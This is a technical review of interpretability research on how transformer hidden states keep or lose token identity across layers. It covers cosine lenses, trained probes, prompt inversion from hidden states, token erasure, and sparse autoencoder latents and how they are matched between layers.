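Raw cosines are also affected by the direction that token embeddings share, because states at a given layer tend to have a common component too. Write a state as $x = \mu + \tilde{x}$, where $\mu$ is the average state at that layer, and an embedding as $e_v = \bar{e} + \tilde{e}_v$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding. Then

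$$x \cdot e_v = x \cdot \bar{e} + \mu \cdot \tilde{e}_v + \tilde{x} \cdot \tilde{e}_v.$$

The term $x \cdot \bar{e}$ shifts every vocabulary item's score equally. The term $\mu \cdot \tilde{e}_v$ favours the same items at every position, whatever the text. Only $\tilde{x} \cdot \tilde{e}_v$ can link a particular state to a particular token. Centring isolates this term by subtracting both averages before taking the cosine.

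A direction shared by all states and embeddings can greatly raise the cosine between them. Suppose each state has a shared part of length 3, each embedding has a shared part of length 1 in the same direction, and both also have an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine between a state and the token's embedding is then 0.67 if their individual parts are orthogonal and 0.89 if they match perfectly. Centring removes the shared parts, which changes these values to 0 and 1.

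A shared component can also determine which embedding is nearest. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) applied the nearest-embedding lookup to BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, after the model had been trained to classify film reviews. In one review, the embedding of "ashamed" remained the nearest to that word's state through layer 9 of 12. At the last layer, the nearest embedding at many positions was that of "scenery", a word that does not occur in the review. A large $\mu \cdot \tilde{e}_v$ for "scenery" would produce this result.

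Lys and colleagues do not describe any centring, so the height of their cosine curves is weak evidence of how much of the token remains. The depth at which the curves cross is more reliable, because nearly every token in running text serves once as the input and once as the next token. Over a long sample, the shared terms therefore contribute about equally to both averages and largely cancel in the difference.

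### A trained map instead of a fixed direction

A state can lose its alignment with the embedding while the token remains easy to extract, as in the quarter turn from the first section. To test for this, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the states. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict the input token at different depths in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and in two models designed to compare texts by meaning. Their probe applies an affine map to the state, then compares the result with every input embedding by cosine:

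$$z = x_\ell W_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad s_v = \frac{z \cdot e_v}{\|z\|\,\|e_v\|}.$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to raise the probability of the correct token while leaving the language model unchanged. An appendix describes the training targets as next tokens, but accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, which only makes sense if the targets were the current tokens.

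Rizwan and colleagues found that accuracy fell to its lowest point in roughly the middle half of the network, partly recovered in later layers, and dropped again near the end. They found the same pattern across model families, including in a model with bidirectional attention.

If $W_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the probe is simply a nearest-embedding lookup by cosine. In a tied model, this is the logit lens apart from normalisation. The direction measure is therefore the same probe with its map fixed, and the accuracy that training adds measures re-encoding, meaning information about the token that the model has moved to other directions. (The tuned lens, a well-known variant of the logit lens, likewise adds a trained affine map for each layer, but its target is the model's prediction.)

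However, part of that gain would come from centring. Setting $b_\ell = -\mu$ and leaving $W_\ell$ at the identity subtracts the average state, which could improve accuracy without any re-encoding. A fairer baseline would fix the matrix at the identity and train only the bias. Rizwan and colleagues do not report accuracy for either baseline, and Lys and colleagues did not train a probe, so the two papers together don't show how large the gap is at each depth.

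Lys and colleagues describe an early stage in which states match the input, a middle stage in which they match nothing recognisable, and a late stage in which they match the next token. The states do not match the input again in that account, but the probe's accuracy at identifying the input token partly recovers in the later layers. If both patterns hold in the same model, the information that returns must lie mostly outside the embedding direction. A linear map could learn to infer the input token from the model's prediction, so the model need not have kept a copy of the token for later use. For example, if a state strongly predicts "Obama", the current token is probably "Barack".

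The valley is harder to interpret, because low accuracy can mean either that the token is hard to extract or that the probe had too little data. Rizwan and colleagues typically used at most 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens, or about 150,000 examples. For Llama 3.2 3B, whose states have 3,072 dimensions, $W_\ell$ has about 9.4 million entries. $W_\ell$ starts as the identity, so the probe has little to learn in the early layers but much more wherever the model has re-encoded the token.

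The probes' training objective also includes a penalty of $10^{-6}\,\|W_\ell - I\|_F^2$ for moving away from the identity. This is probably too weak to matter, because a map that rotated every direction by 90 degrees would add only about 0.006 to the loss, which is tiny compared with the cross-entropy of a probe that often gets the token wrong. Training with several times as much data would show whether the valley becomes shallower.

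### Similarity between sentences

The probe looks for a map that works for the whole vocabulary. Even if no such map exists, two sentences that share words can have similar states, because a given token may leave the same trace in both. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with sentence triplets, each with an anchor, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the anchor's words but changes the meaning. In one, the anchor is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor replaces the anchor's "inside" with "outside".

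At each layer, they represented a sentence either by the average of its states or by its last state, and scaled the resulting vectors to length 1. A triplet $(a, p, d)$ counts as a success if

$$\|a - p\| < \min\big(\|a - d\|,\ \|p - d\|\big),$$

so that the anchor and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, this would happen a third of the time. They used 4,752 triplets like the one above, from a benchmark called SugarCrepe++, and another 125,000 about facts, in which the distractor asks the same question about a different person or place.

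Failures occurred throughout the networks and became less common only in the later layers. With averaged states, the success rate often dipped in the middle of the network, at about the depth where the token probe was weakest. On SugarCrepe++, failures remained common even in the later layers. The models trained to compare texts by meaning were nearly perfect on the factual triplets, but they also performed poorly when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation.

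Wording therefore affects how similar states are, even in layers where a linear probe identifies the tokens poorly. We can't conclude from this that individual embeddings survive, because a distractor shares the anchor's word order and topic as well as its words, and any of these could make the two sentences' states similar. A layer that represents meaning poorly would also fail the test, because the paraphrase would be far from the anchor. Rizwan and colleagues found evidence of this in the same layers, where the models did worse on standard tests of meaning, such as classification and retrieval.

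### Exact recovery

When a probe fails, the token is still there to be found: by the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, exact states almost surely determine the prompt. The proof fixes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their states at the last position as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

Embeddings, attention, layer normalisation and smooth activation functions are all real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around any point. Therefore $h$ is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, and parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely lie outside that set.

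One setting of the parameters that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off all the blocks leaves only the direct path, where each state is an embedding plus a position vector. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the differing token to the last position. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

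Training cannot undo this, because each step of gradient descent is an analytic map of the parameters and, under the theorem's conditions, cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the parameters still almost surely produce no collisions. The guarantee can fail if someone deliberately constructs a collision, for example by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings, and it does not cover rounding.

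The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the states are. Among 100,000 prompts, the smallest distance between any two last-position states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. All three are far above 0.000001, the threshold Nikolaou and colleagues set for a collision. They did not correct these distances for the growth in the states' norm, so the increase with depth doesn't necessarily mean that prompts become easier to tell apart.

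The inversion algorithm SIPIT needs the state at every position of one layer, and uses gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. The running time rose only slightly with depth. SIPIT tolerates noise of up to half the distance between the two closest candidates. It recovered every token from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits.

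SIPIT can read the token at any depth because it uses the language model as the decoder and already has the preceding text. A later block has neither advantage and must extract what it needs in a single pass from one normalised state per position. The theorem does not establish how accessible the token is to such a block.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) provides some evidence on whether the differences between prompts' hidden states affect the model's predictions. In the middle layer of ten models, Bell found the 128 directions to which the prediction loss is most sensitive, then measured how much of the distance between neighbouring prompts lies within them. For a model with $d$ dimensions, the fraction was close to $\sqrt{128/d}$ (about 18% when $d$ is 4,096), which is about what 128 random directions would capture. The differences that allow a search to identify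 the prompt are therefore not concentrated in the directions that most affect the loss.

They are not especially fragile either. Bell tried 1,536 ways of adding Gaussian noise to the states. None made the prompt even moderately hard to pick out from a list of candidates while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate. These results are about whole prompts, and the input token is only part of what distinguishes one prompt from another.

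### Near-collapse of similar tokens

Jaiswal and colleagues measured near-zero distances between similar tokens, such as "1847" and "1851", which seems to show how inaccessible a token's identity can become. They use this result to motivate an architecture that supplies that identity again at every layer.

However, these are absolute distances, and Jaiswal and colleagues do not report the states' norms. This matters because the MLP block reads the state after RMSNorm. If two states both have length $r$ and lie a distance $\delta$ apart, then after RMSNorm, and before its learned scale, their distance is

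$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\delta}{r}.$$

The one-billion-parameter model has 2,048 dimensions, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 45. A raw distance of 0.1 becomes 4.5 if the states have length 1, and 0.45 if they have length 10. The same value on the heat map could therefore represent a clear difference in an early layer and a slight difference in a later one.

The difficulty is clearest before the first block, where the two states are just the two embeddings. A near-zero distance there means that the embeddings are short or similar, since no layer has run that could have collapsed them.

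The lower bound on the error of an MLP block still holds, but it depends on the product $L\delta$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the block can stretch a distance. If $\delta$ is the distance between raw states, $L$ must include the normalisation, which stretches small differences by up to $\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$. The block can therefore be most sensitive where the states have small norms and $\delta$ is small as a result, so a small $\delta$ alone doesn't show that the bound is restrictive.

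Comparisons at the same depth are more reliable, because the norms are likely to be similar. The smaller increase in distance between pairs of numbers in late layers therefore suggests that numbers are harder to tell apart in this model. To measure collapse over depth, one could divide each distance by the states' norm and use pairs of unrelated words in the same sentences as a baseline.

### Tokens that merge into words

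Some tokens instead fade early because they are fragments of a longer word or name. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and the identity of "astern" is of little use once the model has recognised the word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For every layer, they trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text to predict the current token, the next one and each of the three before it.

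At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the preceding tokens and the current token dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues had expected this token to carry information about the tokens before it. On their project page, they place the loss around layer 10 of 32. The same drop appeared at the last token of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, but not at other tokens.

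They called this effect token erasure. In the previous section, erasure meant that a block writes against the embedding direction. That could explain the probe results, but the embedding could equally have been diluted, or the model could have re-encoded the token at these positions in a way that a probe trained on ordinary text cannot read. Imbalances in the training data did not seem to explain the effect when Feucht and colleagues checked.

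The drop was also an unreliable way to identify individual words. Feucht and colleagues used it to score sequences of tokens, on the theory that a large drop marks a sequence the model treats as a single unit. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or names, but the method missed more than 98% of such words and names in the text. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences it found were words or names, although others were recognisable phrases.

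As the last piece of a word becomes harder to read, the whole word can become readable at the same position. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words such as "cats" into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", then looked up the input embedding nearest to the state at the last piece. In Llama2-7B, this was often the embedding of the whole word from layer 8 onwards, and more than 80% of the time around layer 15.

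The embedding of "cats" was never a term in that sum, so the blocks must have written along its direction. Alignment with an embedding is therefore a poor measure of what survives from the input, but this result shows that the middle layers of this model still use directions from the embedding matrix. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokenizer always splits and inserted the hidden state at each word's last piece into a new prompt as if it were an input embedding. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the word 64% of the time.

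Later work has examined how the pieces merge but has not repeated the erasure probes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compared artificially split words with their single-token versions in twelve models. It measured how well the pieces had merged by the cosine similarity between the two versions' states two layers before the end.

In their main experiments, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one block from a successful split into an unsuccessful one. In Llama2-7B, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap to the successful word when the two words shared their last piece, and copying that layer's MLP output closed 53% when they shared their first piece. They conclude that attention brings in information about the earlier piece and that the MLP block combines it with the embedding of the last piece. Merging took one to five layers in models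 that encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention block, as Llama does, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each position.

This timing is compatible with token erasure, since in Llama the pieces have merged before the probes stop identifying the last one. But merging need not remove the last piece's identity. The successful splits in these experiments had an average cosine of about 0.95 with the single-token word. At a cosine of 0.95, the perpendicular component still has 31% of the state's length, which is more than enough to hold information about how the tokenizer split the word.

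When the model fails to merge the pieces of a split word, the last piece can determine the prediction. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B predicts much the same continuations as after the single token "advanced", such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

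## Which sparse autoencoder latents respond to particular tokens, and at what depth?

Researchers have found latents that respond to particular tokens at every depth they have examined, including layers where hardly any latent still reads along the direction of an input embedding. Their number depends on the test, the language model and the dictionary's training.

### Tests for a lexical latent

The most direct way to find a lexical latent, which responds to its token whatever the context, is to run the model on a large sample of text, sum the latent's activation for each token, and calculate what share of the total comes from the top few tokens. A high share does not prove that a latent is lexical. One that activates on "bank" only in articles about finance would have a share of 1, even though it depends on context. Inserting "bank" into a recipe would reveal this, because the latent would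 stay inactive.

Another way to test a latent is to multiply its encoder direction by the embedding matrix, which gives each token a score without running any text. A token scores high if the latent reads its embedding directly. But this test detects only the original embedding, so it can miss a latent that responds to the same token through a direction that a later block wrote.

### Reading a latent from its weights

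Liu and Deng used the weights to examine both what activates a latent and what it writes. For latent $i$, they compute two scores for every vocabulary item:

$$l_E^i = W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(\cdot,i)} W_E^\top, \qquad l_U^i = \mathrm{FinalNorm}\big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}\big)\, W_U.$$

The encoder–embedding projection $l_E^i$ is high for tokens whose embeddings would activate the latent. The decoder–unembedding projection $l_U^i$ treats the decoder direction as if it were a final state, and is high for tokens that the latent would make more likely. For either projection, a latent passes if it meets three criteria:

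- The top ten tokens have similar spellings. The measure is the average Levenshtein similarity between pairs, which is one minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token.
- The top ten tokens have similar embeddings, measured by their average cosine.
- A few tokens dominate, so that a softmax over the top 100 scores has low entropy.

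Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each criterion at its median in one layer and applied it to all the others, so the percentage of latents that pass depends partly on this choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average encoder–embedding pass rate fell from 12.5% to 3.2% as they moved the cut-offs from lenient to strict, but the ranking of the layers stayed broadly the same.

They call the latents that pass "semantic", which is broader than lexical. One of them, in Gemma-2-9B, has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" among its top tokens. As a check, they showed another language model each latent's top five tokens and asked whether those tokens had a common meaning. Its answers agreed well with the criteria (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, the comparison left out latents that met only some of the criteria, which are probably the hardest to classify.

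| Model | Embeddings | Encoder–embedding pass rate | Decoder–unembedding pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | untied | very high in the first layers, negligible after the first third | near zero in the first layers, over 50% in the last |
| Gemma-2-2B | tied | U-shaped, 25% on average | U-shaped, 24% on average |
| Gemma-2-9B | tied | U-shaped, 25% on average | U-shaped, 26% on average |

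In Llama, the two curves cross at layer 11 of 32, where both are below 1%. Early latents recognise input tokens and late latents promote output tokens, with little overlap. Gemma 2 may well have the same two populations, but it uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a latent of either type can pass both tests if its encoder and decoder directions are similar. In the Gemma-2-9B dictionaries, the cosine between these directions averages about 0.8, although it drops to about 0.55 in early layers. The cosine is much lower in Llama.

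The next attention block may make particular use of Llama's early token latents. Liu and Deng calculated from the weights how strongly each latent's decoder direction could influence attention in the following layer. In Llama's early layers, latents that match input embeddings could have more influence than other latents. In its later layers and in most layers of Gemma 2, the matching latents tend to have less influence than the others.

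The entropy criterion makes the fall in Llama's encoder–embedding curve harder to interpret. Entropy over 100 tokens is at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$, and the cut-off for this projection is 4.598 in Llama and even closer to the maximum in the Gemma models, so a latent can pass with an almost flat distribution. For scores this close together, the entropy is roughly $\ln 100 - s^2/2$, where $s$ is their standard deviation, so the criterion effectively requires $s$ to be at least 0.12 in Llama. But $s$ is proportional to the length of the encoder direction, which this projection does not normalise. If encoder directions get shorter with depth, some latents would fail for that reason alone. Scaling all encoder directions to length 1 first would remove this effect.

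Liu and Deng tested the decoder side by intervention, at eight depths in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. At each depth they sampled 100 latents that passed, ran the model on the text that activates each latent most strongly, and set the latent to zero at the position where its activation peaked. This changed the logit of the latent's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a latent that was active at the same position but had failed all three criteria changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. The passing latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

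The paired latents had decoder directions of similar length, but Liu and Deng did not match their activations. Since the passing latent was at its peak activation, part of the gap may come from removing a larger vector. They also point out that setting a latent to zero cannot test the encoder side, because it removes what the latent writes without showing what activates it.

### A latent for "Ex"

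Latent 16382 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B has "Ex", "ex" and "EX" as its top tokens under the decoder–unembedding projection, followed by fragments such as "exh" and "exc". It passes all three criteria: its spelling similarity is 0.33 (above the cut-off of 0.19), its embedding similarity is 0.48 (above 0.33) and its entropy is 0.46 (below 0.55). The spelling similarity is this low only because the measure treats capitals as different letters, so "ex" and "EX" have a similarity of zero.

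The latent might predict that "ex" comes next, or it might activate on the token "ex" and help rebuild what remains of its embedding. This ambiguity of tied embeddings, described in the first section, affects both projections because either kind of latent would read and write along the same row of the shared matrix.

The ablation test also does not show whether the vector is a memory of the input token or a prediction of the next one. In both cases, removing a vector along the row for "ex" lowers the logit of "ex" on the direct path to the output. Depth does not help here either, because layer 27 is 64% of the way through the network, and Lys and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B shifts from the input token to the next token at about the same relative depth.

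The positions where a latent is active could show whether it encodes "ex" as the current token or predicts it as the next one. A latent that encodes "ex" should be active at positions that hold the token, and one that predicts it should be active at the positions just before. Counting activations at both kinds of position for every latent that passes would divide Gemma's U-shaped curves into an input part and an output part.

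### Latents that depend on a few tokens

Ma and colleagues measured activations for the latents that best separate reasoning from ordinary text. For each of the top 100 latents in a configuration, they calculated the share of its total activation that fell on the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. Across 14 configurations from the middle and later layers of three models, between 30% and 78% of the latents had more than half of their activation on their top 30 tokens.

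Thirty tokens is a loose limit, so many of these latents may not be strictly lexical. A rarely active latent would also score high automatically. If it activated at only 40 positions in the sample, 30 tokens would cover most of them. The average share also depended on the text, and was lower on mathematics problems than on general questions for every model and layer.

The insertion tests avoid these problems. Ma and colleagues took passages of 64 tokens and added three of a latent's top tokens at the start, throughout the text or in place of other words. They also inserted short sequences of tokens, and counted the method with the strongest effect. The response rates of 45% to 90% mentioned in the first section come from the same 14 configurations. Latents in Gemma 2 responded more weakly. On general questions, 43% of latents responded in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but only one in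 the smaller model and six in the larger showed a large increase.

Ma and colleagues compared the methods in only one configuration, where putting the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of the latents. A token there has almost no context before it, so the result is good evidence that the token can activate the latent by itself, but weaker evidence about how the latent responds to the same token in the middle of a passage.

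Ma and colleagues also measured how much latents concentrate on a few tokens across all layers of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. Concentration was lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones, similar to the U-shape in Gemma 2. The calculation uses the tokens in the text, not the weights, so tied embeddings cannot produce the late rise by confusing inputs with outputs. But a late latent can still concentrate on a few input tokens because it predicts what follows them. For example, a latent that predicts "Obama" would activate mostly on "Barack".

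The training objective may itself favour latents of this kind. Ma and colleagues model a state in a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation, with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over many other directions. They assume that the dictionary has one latent for each direction. With a penalty of $\lambda$ on total activation, the best code then moves every coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets any smaller coordinate to zero.

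With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 directions of variation, the cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.75. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25, so nearly all are set to zero. By Ma and colleagues' bound, at most 1.4% of the variation's squared length survives on average. An SAE could therefore keep the word and lose most of what varies between pieces of reasoning. In this model, however, the variation has no structure of its own. If certain kinds of reasoning step recur, training could give them latents too.

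### Lexical latents after the embedding projection has vanished

Both papers studied Llama-3.1-8B using sparse autoencoders from the Llama Scope collection. At layer 16, Ma and colleagues found that 83 of the top 100 latents responded to inserted tokens on the mathematics data, and 67 on the general questions. Yet Liu and Deng found that by that depth, almost no latents have encoder directions that match input embeddings.

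These findings could both be true. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, so a pass rate of 1% would still leave 328, and only a latent-by-latent comparison could show that these are not the ones that respond. The criteria also differ; for example, a latent for "wait", "but" and "let" depends on three tokens but would probably fail the test for similar spelling.

Re-encoding can explain the rest, because after a quarter turn like the one in the first section, a latent can detect its token every time and still score zero for it in the embedding projection. This can happen even if the blocks don't erase the original embedding. If they add a rotated copy that is much stronger than what remains of the original, an SAE can reduce its error more by reconstructing the copy.

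### Random transformers

A more general version of this argument appears in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025). Suppose that the inputs to a layer have the form $x = zD + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is sparse, the rows of $D$ are directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

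$$xW = z(DW) + \varepsilon W.$$

$W$ changes the directions but not the sparse vector $z$. In the simplest case, $D$ is the embedding matrix and $z$ has a single 1 marking which token is present. An SAE trained on the output could then find the same token latents as one trained on the input, if $W$ keeps the directions distinct.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them, to see how much of this structure remains in a network that has learned nothing. In one version, they randomised every weight except those in the embedding and unembedding matrices, and in another they randomised those too. They also built a control that kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that a token such as "the" had no consistent embedding.

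They then had a language model describe what activates each latent, and tested how well the description identified the tokens on which the latent was active. For the larger Pythia models, the descriptions worked about as well in the random networks as in the trained ones. In the control, the descriptions were barely better than guessing.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens, using the examples that activated it most strongly. Latents in the trained models became less token-specific from layer to layer, while those in the random networks tended to stay specific to one or a few tokens at every depth.

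Lexical latents therefore don't require trained blocks or even trained embeddings. It seems to be enough that every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector. So a lexical latent deep in a trained model is not by itself evidence that the model learned to keep the token's identity there. The trained models appear to preserve less of this structure than models with random weights do.

The experiment doesn't distinguish the original embedding from re-encoded copies, because a random MLP block also produces a different output for each token. Liu and Deng's encoder–embedding projection would work just as well on a random network and could measure how much of the structure still lies along the embeddings.

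It is also unclear why the trained Pythia models showed no late return to token-specific latents like the one in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. The models may differ, or the results may differ because Ma and colleagues used a different kind of text and counted all of a latent's activation on it, not just the strongest examples.

### Dictionaries with a table of tokens

To measure how much of a deep state in a trained model is determined by the current token, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran each vocabulary item through a model with only a start marker before it and recorded the state at each layer. This context-free state includes everything the blocks add in response to the token, so it can be compared with a deep state even if the blocks have re-encoded the token.

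In a comparison covering 38,000 ordinary prompts and several models, the last state of a prompt had a very high cosine with the context-free state of some token at every layer. The prompt's actual last token often ranked close to the best match. The high cosines could come largely from a component that all states share. The ranking is better evidence, because a shared component would not favour the right token.

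The same method can detect lexical latents that projecting onto the embeddings would miss. In a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of latents activated on at least one token presented in this way. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in this family of dictionaries mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

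They attribute this partly to word frequency. Common tokens and phrases occur so often in the training data that an SAE can reduce its average error by giving them their own latents. In larger dictionaries, each latent also responded to fewer tokens. The share of lexical latents therefore depends on the data and dictionary size as well as on what the model's states contain.

Their remedy is to give the SAE a learned vector $T_t$ for every token $t$, which it adds to the reconstruction:

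$$\hat{x} = z W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + T_t.$$

The table of vectors starts from the context-free states at that layer, and training then adjusts it. The latents no longer have to supply what the table already provides. In the resulting dictionaries for GPT-2 small, fewer than 5% of the latents activated on any single token shown alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 latents from each dictionary by hand, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE, though they caution that the sample was small.

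The table also improved reconstruction in deep layers. The figures below show how much Pythia-1.4B's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original state.

| Layer (of 24) | Ordinary SAE | SAE with token table | Share of the added loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The table removes about three percentage points at each depth, but this is a smaller share of the total in deeper layers. Since the table's contribution depends only on the current token, states at layer 20 must still have a sizeable component that the token predicts, though that component need not lie along the embedding. The SAEs in this comparison were undertrained, so the gap might narrow with more data, although Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up.

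### Averaging over passages

An SAE can also learn fewer surface latents if it never sees individual tokens. In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, introduced SAEs that encode the average state of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} x_t.$$

If the word "wait" occurs once in a chunk of 128 tokens, averaging reduces its trace to 1/128, while a property that all the tokens share, such as the topic, keeps its full strength. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, so wording peculiar to the first chunk helps little with the prediction.

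Wang and colleagues trained these SAEs and two token-level ones on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of text and 65,536 latents for each. They then sampled 1,000 random latents from each SAE. A language model assessed each latent from ten passages that strongly activate it, with the source SAE hidden. The latent counted as high-level if a single concept fitted at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them.

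By this standard, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK, the standard token-level SAE in the comparison. With samples of this size, chance cannot explain the difference. But the other 82.8% of BatchTopK's latents are not necessarily lexical, because a latent also fails the test if the judge finds no pattern. About two-thirds of Mean-Chunk's latents also fail. Averaging does not remove a word that recurs throughout a chunk, so training to reconstruct the average still rewards a latent for capturing that word.

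Wang and colleagues also tested whether latents can detect reasoning without its usual cue words. For each SAE, they chose the latent that best detected backtracking, in which a writer revises an earlier choice. They had a language model write new passages that contained backtracking but none of the usual cue words. Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of these passages, and the latents from the two token-level SAEs each detected fewer than 5%.

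This test is especially hard for the token-level SAEs because the new passages avoided the words on which their latents had activated. Temporal, the other token-level SAE, had the best recall on the original passages across all five types of reasoning studied.

Some of the contrast also comes from how the researchers scored the latents. A token-level latent counted as detecting backtracking if its activation passed a threshold at any single token. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged BatchTopK's activations over chunks of 128 tokens and reset the threshold, its latent's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, while its rate of correctly rejecting passages with the cue words but no backtracking rose by 24 points.

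## How are latents from different layers matched?

Each layer usually has its own dictionary, with its latents in an arbitrary order. An analyst who finds a latent for "wait" at layer 5 and another at layer 20 therefore has to decide whether to count them as the same latent. Two common criteria are the direction criterion, which compares the latents' decoder directions, usually by cosine similarity, and the activation criterion, which compares the tokens on which they activate.

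### A rotated latent

The two criteria give different results for the quarter turn from the first section, which moves token A's state from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A lexical latent for A has the decoder direction (1, 0) before the turn and (0, 1) after it. The cosine between these directions is zero, so the latents are unrelated by direction, but they are the same by activation because both activate on every A and never on token B.

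If a feature's direction turns by 90 degrees over three layers, 30 degrees at a time, its latents in neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but the first and last latents are at right angles. Matching latents one layer at a time can then track a feature that a direct comparison of the first and last latents would miss.

Latents can also match by cosine similarity but not by activation. In a model with tied embeddings, an early latent that represents "ex" as the current token and a late latent that predicts "ex" as the next token can have a cosine near 1, although they activate at different positions.

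A match by activation means the token can be read at both layers. It doesn't show that the information travelled between them, because a later block may have written it again.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, similarly found that latents can change direction during training while their activation stays similar. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, matched latents between checkpoints by activation, and selected the roughly 50 most persistent in each model. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, these latents already activated on much the same tokens as at the end, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. How the latents were selected partly explains the stable activation, but not the change in direction. A method that compared only decoder directions would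 have missed most of these matches.

### Matching by activation

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and compared the activations of every latent with those of every latent in the next layer. They used public SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer, which gave about six billion pairs.

One of their four measures is the Pearson correlation between the two latents' activations. For the others, they counted a latent as active when it reached at least 20% of its maximum. Let $n_u$ be the number of positions where the upstream (earlier) latent is active, $n_d$ the number where the downstream (later) one is, and $n_{ud}$ the number where both are. Then

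$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u + n_d - n_{ud}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d}.$$

Sufficiency is the share of the upstream latent's cases in which the downstream one is also active, and necessity is the reverse.

Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passing through to the next layer if some latent there has a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. They chose this threshold by judging whether the descriptions of paired latents meant the same thing. One latent for "panic" passed through from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. But more than half of the latents at each layer had no such counterpart, and in later layers the share rose to 80%.

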